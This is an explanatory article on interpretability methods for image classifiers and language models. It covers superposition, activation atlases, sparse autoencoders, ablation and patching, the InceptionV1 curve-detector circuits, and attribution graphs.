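Unit 55 of mixed4e, one of GoogLeNet's middle layers, responds strongly to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. *Feature Visualization* shows all three in a varied set of optimised images. A fox and a car have no obvious property in common, so these aren't facets of one concept in the way that footballs and golf balls are both balls. Researchers call a unit that responds to several unrelated features polysemantic.

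The images of this unit can be accurate without showing how the network distinguishes a cat from a car, because the unit may activate equally for both. Later layers can separate the two only by combining this unit with others, as the network probably did to recognise the planted fork.

### Neurons and random directions

A layer with n neurons turns an image into a list of n activations, h, which we can treat as a point in an n-dimensional activation space. A direction v is a list of n weights, and the image's activation along it is the weighted sum h·v. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. Feature visualisation works for any direction, because the weighted sum has a gradient, as a single neuron's activation does. It can therefore be applied to infinitely many directions in a layer, only n of which are single neurons.

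Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no difference in meaning between single neurons and random directions. They ranked held-out images by the activation of one neuron, then by the activation along a random direction, and compared the top images from each ranking. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for a random direction might share a feature, such as a rounded stroke at the top, just as those for a neuron did. AlexNet gave similar results on ImageNet photographs. However, the researchers judged the images by eye, and people can usually find something that ten similar digits share.

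Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a count. They collected images in which people had labelled the regions showing each of about 1,200 concepts, from colours to objects. They called a unit a detector for a concept if the overlap between the regions where it was most active and the concept's labelled regions exceeded 4% of their combined area. In an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, they counted the distinct concepts that had a detector among the 256 units of the fifth convolutional layer. When they applied a random rotation to the layer, which turned each unit into a mixture of all 256, the count fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that a full rotation also greatly reduced interpretability in AlexNets trained on ImageNet and on a larger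 set of scenes.

Rotating a layer's activations loses no information, and if the next step of the network first undoes the rotation, every output stays the same. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but have completely different sets of single-neuron images, one much easier to read than the other.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Olah and colleagues report that random directions often look interpretable, but less often than neurons do. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this difference arises because many layers apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

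The rotation experiment does not show that neurons are a complete list of the layer's features either. A random direction mixes all the layer's units, so its failure to match a concept is weak evidence about a carefully chosen direction. The count also gave each unit only its best-matching label, so a unit that responds to several things, like mixed4e 55, would count as a detector of one. When people examined the same kind of layer, they agreed on a description for only 194 of the 256 units.

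### More features than neurons

We would expect polysemantic units if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. On their account, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with n.

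The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, with directions 120 degrees apart:

- fur, along (1, 0)
- wheels, along (−1/2, 0.866)
- text, along (−1/2, −0.866)

If an image contains fur, wheels and text in amounts f, w and t, each between 0 and 1, the activations are

neuron 1 = f − w/2 − t/2

neuron 2 = 0.866w − 0.866t

Neuron 1 is most active for an image with fur and nothing else. Neuron 2 is most active for wheels without text. (Fur makes no difference to neuron 2, so even a slight penalty on unnecessary content removes it.) The complete set of single-neuron images is a picture of fur and a picture of wheels. Text appears in neither, although the layer represents it just as strongly. To find it, we have to maximise the activation along its own direction, which is

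−(1/2) × neuron 1 − 0.866 × neuron 2 = t − f/2 − w/2

This is highest for an image of text alone.

Minimising neuron 2 would also have revealed text, so the gap here comes from looking only at maxima. With more features, even maxima and minima together can miss a feature. Suppose four features lie along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a fifth lies along (0.707, 0.707), and only one feature occurs at a time. The maxima and minima of the two neurons show the first four. The fifth gives each neuron an activation of 0.707, which is neither its highest nor its lowest. If features can occur together, the fifth appears in the image that maximises each neuron, but always mixed with another feature.

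The rest of the network can still use all three features in the original example by computing the activation along each of the three directions and applying a ReLU. Fur alone gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When fur and wheels are both present, each gives 1/2 instead of 1. When all three features are present, their directions cancel and both of the layer's activations are zero, just as they are for an image with none of the features. The method therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each occurs independently in 5% of images, two or more occur together in about 0.7%.

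### Evidence from small networks

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements. They made artificial data in which each feature was usually zero, and trained small networks to squeeze the features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of feature strengths, the columns of W are the feature directions, and b is a list of constants. The training loss was the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

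With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how often the features were zero. When they were never zero, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90% it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never represented more features than it had dimensions.

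A simplified form of the loss explains the difference. For equally important features and no ReLU, it is roughly

L = Σᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the penalty for leaving features out and the second is the penalty for interference between them. Keeping two features at right angles and dropping the third gives a loss of 1. The triangle of fur, wheels and text keeps all three features, but each of its six ordered pairs has a dot product of −1/2, so interference gives a loss of 6 × 1/4 = 1.5. With a ReLU, and only one feature present at a time, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, so the triangle has zero loss and is better than dropping a feature.

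This is strong evidence that superposition can arise, but weaker evidence about how common it is. The features were independent and known in advance, and Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Nobody has a list of the true features in a trained network, so the evidence there has to be indirect, such as interpretable directions that don't match any single neuron.

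### Combining neurons by hand

One response is to visualise neurons together. When Olah and colleagues optimised an image for the sum of a "black and white" neuron and a "mosaic" neuron, they got a black-and-white mosaic. To see how two neurons interact, they also moved gradually from one neuron's objective to the other's, adding a term that kept the images aligned.

A layer has too many combinations of units to visualise them all. A layer with 512 units has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and at 25 seconds per image, a typical time for MACO, one image of each pair would take about 38 days. There are over 22 million triples. Even a single pair can be weighted in many ways. Olah and colleagues note that hundreds of directions interact in a real network, and admit to having "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions".

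### The activation atlas

Photographs can help choose the combinations. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, visualised the ones that actually occur when a network processes images. They built an atlas for a layer of InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run a million ImageNet training photographs through the network, and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
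2. Use UMAP, a method for making two-dimensional maps of high-dimensional data, to place similar activations near one another.
3. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Make an image for each average by feature visualisation.
5. Label each cell with the class that its activations support most, estimated from the gradient of the class logits.

The usual objective is h·v, where h is the image's activation vector and v is the direction of a cell's average. It can be large even when h points in a rather different direction from v, provided that h is long enough. For v = (1, 0), the activations (2, 2) score higher than (1.9, 0), even though the second vector points exactly along v. For the fourth step, Carter and colleagues therefore multiplied h·v by a power of the cosine of the angle between h and v, which rewards images whose activations point in nearly the same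 direction as v.

The atlas for a middle layer has regions of animal heads, fur, water, text and people. An atlas of the final layer led to a testable prediction by suggesting that one detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. Adding a small picture of a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 photographs, the answer changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs. The researchers had selected the patches, so this isn't the success rate of predictions in general, but it shows that an overview of common combinations can reveal faults that people hadn't been looking for.

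Averaging discards some of what the layer represents. In the example with two neurons, a photograph with only fur and another with only wheels have an average activation of (0.25, 0.433), which is also the activation for a single photograph with both at half strength. An image of that average can't show which case it came from. UMAP makes averages of such different activations less likely by grouping similar ones, but Carter and colleagues warn that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages. UMAP's settings also affect the map.

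Carter and colleagues also see the loss of compositional structure as a limitation. A layer builds its activations from parts that can recombine, but the atlas shows whole combinations and is little help in predicting what a new combination would do. It also covers only the kinds of photograph that went into it. The atlas is global in that it surveys a layer, but unlike a single-neuron image, it needs a dataset.

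### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the parts. From a layer's activations h, it computes a strength zᵢ for each feature in its learned list, or dictionary, and adds up the features' directions dᵢ to reconstruct h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the weights, directions and constants to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The squared error keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second term, an L1 penalty, favours using few features. Each direction must have a fixed length, or the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths for each input. The dictionary can have many more features than there are neurons. The autoencoder in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance,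 has 8,192 features for 768 activations.

The example with two neurons shows why the penalty can help find features that looking at single neurons would miss. Text produces the activations −0.5 and −0.866. A dictionary that includes the direction for text can reproduce them with one feature at a strength of 1. A dictionary made of the neurons' own directions, positive and negative, needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.866, for a total of 1.366. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is lower for the dictionary that includes the direction for text.

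The penalty also introduces some error by design. For a single feature with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest when the estimated strength z is 1 − λ/2, slightly below the true value.

Once the autoencoder is trained, feature visualisation can be applied to its features by changing only the optimisation target. The optimiser runs the image through the network up to the chosen layer, applies the encoder, and adjusts the image by gradient ascent to increase one feature's activation.

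### Learned features in image classifiers

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives the most direct evidence that neuron images miss features. Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues visualised in 2017, using activations from the ImageNet training photographs. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the layer mixed3b that each respond to curves at a particular orientation, but there were gaps at some orientations. The autoencoder features included close matches to the known neurons and others that filled several of the gaps. Gorton checked this with drawn curves of many orientations and sizes, which is better evidence than a visualisation alone. A complete set of neuron images for the layer would not have shown the detectors that filled the gaps.

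Some of the new detectors may only represent combinations of existing neurons. A curve whose orientation lies between those preferred by two neurons may excite both moderately, and an autoencoder with spare dictionary entries can give that combination its own entry. The number of curve features would then depend partly on the size of the dictionary.

Gorton also found that some polysemantic neurons split into clearer parts. One neuron that responded to boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side, divided into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Another, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, divided mainly into a detector for each orientation and a third feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an autoencoder error, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased,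 the double-curve feature weakened and the two single-curve features grew stronger. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the strength of the penalty affects which features the autoencoder learns.

These are selected examples from what Gorton calls a very early report. Gorton thinks they are representative but doesn't try to show it systematically. Gorton interpreted each feature using photographs sampled from ten intervals of its activation range, along with visualisations, so the interpretations rest on more than the strongest activations.

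A later result in the same paper complicates the idea of listing a layer's features. Mixed3b consists of parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton first trained the autoencoder on one branch to save computation. An autoencoder trained on the whole layer found no feature that lay entirely within that branch, and the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports examples of superposition across layers, so a complete list for one layer might still miss features spread over several layers.

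*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applied activation maximisation to features that an autoencoder had learned from the 512 activations just before a network's classifier. The network was a ResNet-18 adapted to ten classes of photograph. For one feature, the optimised image started as noise, developed circles and ended with objects that had the dimpled texture of a golf ball. This shows that the technique works on learned features, but it is a weak test of whether they reveal something new, because "golf ball" was one of the ten classes and maximising its logit might have produced a similar image.

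The autoencoder in *SALVE* is also unusual because its encoder has no ReLU. Each feature's strength is therefore a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a constant, and it can be negative. Maximising this strength is the same as visualising a direction, and would miss whatever drives the feature strongly negative. Flovik suggests that larger and more varied problems would need other kinds of autoencoder. Zhou and colleagues sample natural-looking images for a feature, which changes how the feature appears, but they take the list of features as given.

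### What the dictionary leaves out

A learned feature depends more on data than a neuron does. Its image can still start from noise, but the autoencoder learns the feature itself from activations on a chosen dataset. Suppose the dataset for the two-neuron layer contained fur and wheels but no text. Nothing in training would lead the autoencoder to learn the direction for text, because omitting it would cause no error. Optimisation couldn't fix this afterwards, because nobody would know which direction to optimise.

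Gorton trained the autoencoders on the same photographs as the network, which is about the best match available. The problem is more serious when a network's training data are secret. For example, an autoencoder trained on CLIP's activations for ImageNet photographs might never learn a feature for the *Star Wars* material that optimisation revealed.

An autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations exactly, even on the dataset it was trained on. *From What to How* (2025), which studies CLIP, includes the difference between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ as an explicit error term, ε = h − ĥ. Images of the learned features can't show what ε contains, because ε isn't part of any feature in the dictionary.

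Estimates of how much an autoencoder leaves unexplained vary a great deal. The aircraft study reports that its autoencoder explained 99.78% of the variance in activations for new images from the same narrow collection. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) applied autoencoders with 8,192 features to a varied set of photographs. For a mid-sized DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, it reports a residual of 0.39 with 32 active features per input and 0.30 with 128. The paper describes its residuals as small, but they were larger for most of its image models than for most of its text models.

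A high percentage of explained variance can also be misleading. Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance and an autoencoder reproduces it perfectly. If the autoencoder explains 95% overall, the missing 5% is half of the variance in all the other directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this pattern in the models it examined. The dominant direction accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error, so the usual score hid substantial errors elsewhere. The autoencoders still did better than principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions with the most variance. Handling the dominant direction separately reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, a language model, but by less than 5% in the others tested. The 99.78% in the aircraft study may have the same weakness, because the researchers didn't rescale the activations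 to equalise their variance.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and use the same number of features, yet preserve different information. For the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one autoencoder might return (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Both have a total squared error of 0.25 and use one feature per input, but each halves the activation that the other reproduces exactly.

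### Whether the features belong to the network

Training a sparse autoencoder again on the same data can produce a different dictionary, which suggests that the features are not simply there in the network. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The problem appeared in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. It was worse for autoencoders that keep the k largest feature strengths than for those with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

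*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence. It estimates how likely each feature is to reappear in another run, and finds that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features each had little effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in text, but together they occupied roughly the same region of activation space in every run. Two autoencoders can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. The plane would then be a real property of the network, but an image of either pair would partly reflect an arbitrary choice of directions.

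The share of stable features depends on how many features the autoencoder uses per input. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, after training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder used 64 per input and about 56% when it used 128. With 256, almost none were stable, and more training made hardly any difference. A classifier could predict from a single run which features would be stable, ranking a stable feature above an unstable one about 87% of the time. Researchers could therefore visualise only the features that are likely to reappear, which would make the list more reliable but still incomplete.

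Stability alone wouldn't make the features correct. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial data with known features, where they could check the answer. Three of four leading kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. On real activations, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values:

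| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How interpretable the features are | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting known properties from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that these tests can barely distinguish trained features from the partly random versions. Trained features may still be meaningful, since the partly random versions could adapt whatever the researchers hadn't fixed. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar problem in 2013, when random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

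*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features found in randomly initialised transformers can get interpretability scores similar to those of features found in trained ones. A randomly initialised network hasn't learned anything from data, so the interpretability of its features must come from the inputs, the architecture or the method of interpretation. A good score therefore isn't enough to show that the network learned a feature.

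Practical results have also disappointed many researchers, and Korznikov and colleagues cite a growing number of negative results when people use the features for other tasks. One reply is that these tasks are the wrong test of the method. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering things that researchers didn't already know to look for. For that purpose, a dictionary can be incomplete and change from run to run, as long as someone tests the hypotheses drawn from it. Gorton's missing curve detectors, for example, appeared in the dictionary first and then responded to drawn curves as predicted. But this reply defends sparse autoencoders only as a source of hypotheses, because a global description also has to include the features that a particular dictionary missed.

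## From what a unit detects to what the network does with it

The image of a hidden unit shows what activates it. During optimisation, the gradient runs from the unit back to the pixels, so the weights after the unit do not affect the image. Those later weights determine what the network does when the unit is active, so even a complete list of a layer's features, with a perfect image of each, would not describe how the network uses them.

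### Two networks with the same images

Suppose unit a detects wheels and unit b detects windows. Each has an activation of 1 if its pattern is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. A third unit, c = ReLU(a + b − 1), is 1 only when both patterns are present. Two networks share these three units and differ only in how they combine them at the end:

network 1: output = c = ReLU(a + b − 1)

network 2: output = a + b − c = a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1)

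| Picture | a | b | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car (wheels and windows) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bicycle (wheels only) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| House (windows only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty field | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Network 1 computes "wheels AND windows" and network 2 computes "wheels OR windows". Units a, b and c are the same in both networks, so their visualisations are too. A picture with both wheels and windows also maximises the output of either network. But the networks give different outputs for every picture that contains only one of the two patterns.

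Visualising the outputs more thoroughly could reveal the difference. A bicycle gives network 2 its maximum output, as a car does, so generating a varied batch of images, or slightly penalising unnecessary content, might produce wheels alone. But a single image with both patterns is a correct result for both networks, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

### Describing features by their effects

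Language models offer a convenient way to measure this gap, because a feature's effect appears as text. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested descriptions of about 12,000 features from four models. Roughly four fifths were sparse autoencoder features and the rest were single neurons. For each feature, a language model wrote descriptions from three kinds of evidence:

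- **MaxAct** uses the dataset texts that activate the feature most strongly, which is the usual method.
- **VocabProj** takes the feature's direction and applies the model's last step to it, the multiplication that turns activations into a logit for every token. It lists the tokens that the feature raises or lowers most.
- **TokenChange** holds the feature at a high activation while the model processes 32 random prompts, and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average.

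The researchers then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, another language model read the description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers raised the feature's activation (called steering) while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

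MaxAct did better than the other two methods on the input test but generally worse on the output test, often by margins of up to 15–30%. Descriptions that combined all three kinds of evidence did better than any single method on both tests, except that a more elaborate version of MaxAct did slightly better on the input test.

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly may not reveal everything it does. One feature was active mainly on text about competition in business and finance, but raising its activation made the model more likely to write about war. Together, these results suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues took a sample of 100 features whose descriptions passed both tests and compared the input descriptions from MaxAct with the output descriptions from VocabProj by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features.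 For 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear relation.

The study used dataset examples instead of optimised prompts, but an optimised prompt also shows only what activates a feature, so it should have the same gap. The tests are rough, since a description passes the input test even if the difference in activation is tiny, and the researchers call their output test fairly noisy. VocabProj and TokenChange also depend on the vocabulary, so they may work poorly for a feature that tracks something hard to put into words, such as a position in the text. VocabProj skips all the layers after the feature, and it did worse on the output test for features in early layers, which have more layers after them.

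Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give further evidence that features differ in how much they affect the output. When they excluded features that scored low on a measure of output effect, steering became two to three times as effective and matched existing supervised methods. A researcher who chose features only by how clear their strongest inputs looked would have had no reason to exclude the low-scoring ones.

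Knowing how a feature affects the output can also help researchers find inputs that activate it. Some autoencoder features are called dead because they are never active on the dataset used to describe them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that VocabProj and TokenChange gave for such features in Gemma-2 2B, a small model from Google. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and 9.1% of those in the layers of neurons. Feature visualisation might also find inputs for dead features, since it doesn't depend on the dataset either.

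### Ablation and activation patching

A list of tokens shows what a feature tends to promote, but not whether the model relies on it for a particular answer. To find that out, researchers interfere with the feature and see what changes. Ablation works as follows:

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but replace one unit's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or the unit's average.
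3. Let the later layers compute as usual from the changed activation.
4. Compare the two outputs.

When the input is the picture of a car, setting a to 0 lowers network 1's output from 1 to 0 but leaves network 2's output at 1. Ablation therefore distinguishes two networks whose units have identical feature visualisations. This evidence is causal because the only change made between the runs with and without ablation is to the value of a.

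An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. Network 2 uses a, as the bicycle shows, but ablating a does not change the output for the car because b alone keeps it at 1. Only ablating both units reveals that either is enough. As with visualising combinations of units, there are too many pairs to test them all, and ablation also needs a separate run for each pair on every input.

A large effect from setting a unit to zero can also be misleading. If the unit's activation is always between 5 and 6, the later layers never receive a zero from it, so the output may change because zero is outside the normal range rather than because information is missing. Replacing the activation with its average instead reduces this problem.

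The third step also affects the result. If we ablate a in network 2 but keep c frozen at 1, the output for the car falls to 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. Freezing c measures only a's direct contribution to the output, while recomputing c also includes a's effect through c. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which units were frozen and which were recomputed.

Activation patching replaces the fixed value with the unit's activation on another input:

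1. Choose two inputs that differ in some respect, such as a car and a house.
2. Run the network on the car and store every activation.
3. Run it on the house and record the output.
4. Run it on the house again, but overwrite one unit's activation with the stored value from the car.
5. See how far the output moves towards the output for the car.

In network 1, patching a raises the output for the house from 0 to 1, so the missing wheels account for the difference between the two outputs. Patching b has no effect because both pictures have windows. Network 1's output depends on b just as much as on a, but comparing a car with a house doesn't reveal this. When we start from the empty field instead, patching a alone has no effect in network 1 but produces the full output in network 2.

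Patching is less likely than ablation to create strange activations because it uses values the network produces itself, although the combination of old and new values may still be unusual. The conclusions it supports depend on the chosen pair of inputs. Neither method alone explains why a unit matters or guarantees the same result for other inputs.

Many automatic methods for finding circuits in language models rely on patching or on faster approximations to it. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) criticises these methods for long running times, approximation errors and special requirements, such as non-zero gradients. A common approximation multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the output. For the house in network 1, a + b − 1 is exactly 0, and software usually treats the slope of a ReLU as 0 at that point.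 The approximation therefore predicts that patching a will do nothing, although patching a actually changes the output from 0 to 1. The paper instead uses a set of equations to separate out each component's contribution, followed by pruning.

### Reading and rebuilding the curve detectors

An intervention tests how a network responds to one change at a time. The weights define the computation itself and are the same for every input. The most thorough attempt to interpret the weights of an image classifier is the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1.

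In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied the ten curve neurons in mixed3b. Gorton's autoencoder features later helped to fill the gaps between the orientations these neurons detect. Every image optimised to activate the neurons showed a curve, even when the researchers rewarded variety. They took this as strong evidence that the neurons don't respond about equally to several unrelated things. But they asked whether such extreme images represent a neuron's ordinary behaviour, since the neuron might respond weakly to something unrelated.

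One of the researchers labelled more than 800 images by hand, drawn from the whole range of neuron 379's activations, without seeing how strongly each image activated it. Strong activations came from clear curves at the neuron's preferred orientation, and weaker ones from flatter or imperfect curves. The most negative values before the ReLU came from curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation.

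Strong activations were very rare, however, so the researchers also calculated how much each range of activations contributes to the neuron's average output. For example, an activation of 50 that occurs in 1% of cases contributes 0.5, while an activation of 1 that occurs in 10% of cases contributes only 0.1. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the average output. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and many of the images labelled as something else did contain faint curves on closer inspection. Still, there is better evidence that strong activation indicates a curve than that the neuron has no other role.

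In a more systematic test with artificial drawings, simple curves activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the colour had little effect on the activation, but tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed it greatly, a sensitivity that the optimised images do not show.

The next step was to find out how the network builds these detectors. A person can interpret a weight only if they know what the units it connects detect, and visualisation helps by giving them a way to name those units. A detector for an arch, for instance, should have positive weights from a rising line on the left, a flat line at the top and a falling line on the right. InceptionV1 follows this pattern over several layers, with edge filters feeding simple line detectors, which feed detectors for lines and small curves, which feed the curve detectors in mixed3b.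 The weights for each orientation are roughly rotated copies of the weights for the others, so there is much less to understand than the number of weights suggests.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tested this understanding by rebuilding the detectors from scratch. The researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the rules they had found. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, less than 1% of the network's total. The rebuilt neurons responded to drawn curves much like the originals over a range of sizes and orientations, but they didn't reproduce the originals' ability to cope with different colours and textures.

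Building neurons from an account of the weights tests that account better than a set of matching pictures does, because a wrong account would probably have produced neurons that behaved differently. The account is also global and mechanistic, since the same weights apply to every image. But the researchers spent months on the curve detectors, which they had expected to take a week. Their account explains how the network detects curves but leaves out most of what it later does with them. The method also depends on units that have clear names. If a picture of a polysemantic unit shows only cats, someone who reads its weights will conclude that the network uses cat detectors to recognise cars.

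### Attribution graphs

Neurons in language models are often polysemantic, so researchers usually trace circuits between learned features rather than between neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, introduced the best-known current method and applied it to an 18-layer model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Each layer of these models has two main parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes the information at each position with a large set of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to stand in for the MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, it predicts what the MLPs will output. At layer ℓ, the strengths of its features are

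a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

where x^ℓ is the residual stream and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The predicted MLP output is

ŷ^ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

so each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains that a person has to follow, because a single feature can replace a series of nearly identical ones in successive layers.

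Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The largest one for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These were all prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining it, so the researchers adjust the model for each prompt. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 at some position and the transcoder predicts 4.2. They add a constant error term of 0.8 there, and calculate a separate term for every other layer and position. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the factors that normalise the activations. The adjusted model then gives exactly the same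 output as the original for that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the features are right. On another prompt, the correction of 0.8 would generally be wrong.

With these parts frozen, one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. If a source feature has an activation of 3 and its weight to a target feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. The sum of these contributions, including those from the error terms, is the target's activation before its threshold is applied. An attribution graph shows the active features, input tokens, error terms and possible output tokens as nodes, and the contributions as links between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained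 behaviour.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. On the first path, a feature that detects "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" supports answers ending in 5. Features on the second path estimate that the sum is about 92. Together, the two paths favour 95.

The 6-plus-9 feature does the same job as the AND unit c, and a short argument shows why the model needs such a step. Before its threshold, a feature that reads two numbers directly has an activation of the form h(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + k. Therefore

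h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" from the two numbers in a single step, so an earlier step has to combine particular digits.

When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at dataset examples, they mistook the 6-plus-9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. They corrected the mistake using the graph, along with plots of the feature's activation over all two-digit additions.

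Researchers tested the graph by reversing the sign of groups of features. Reversing those for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which kept the tens digit and changed only the last. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give, but reversing the features for "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The test supports the claim that the two paths are separate, but it doesn't show that anyone can predict the exact result of an intervention.

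In broader tests, the influence of one feature on another in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the adjusted model and in the original pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers that produced the largest effect. Those tests are easier to pass than a test of what a single feature does at a given layer.

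Some graphs explain almost nothing. When the prompt was a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributed the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It left out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because that happens in the attention patterns, which the method freezes. Ameisen and colleagues report many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". When a prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also show only active features by default, so if a model answers a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features, those features don't appear.

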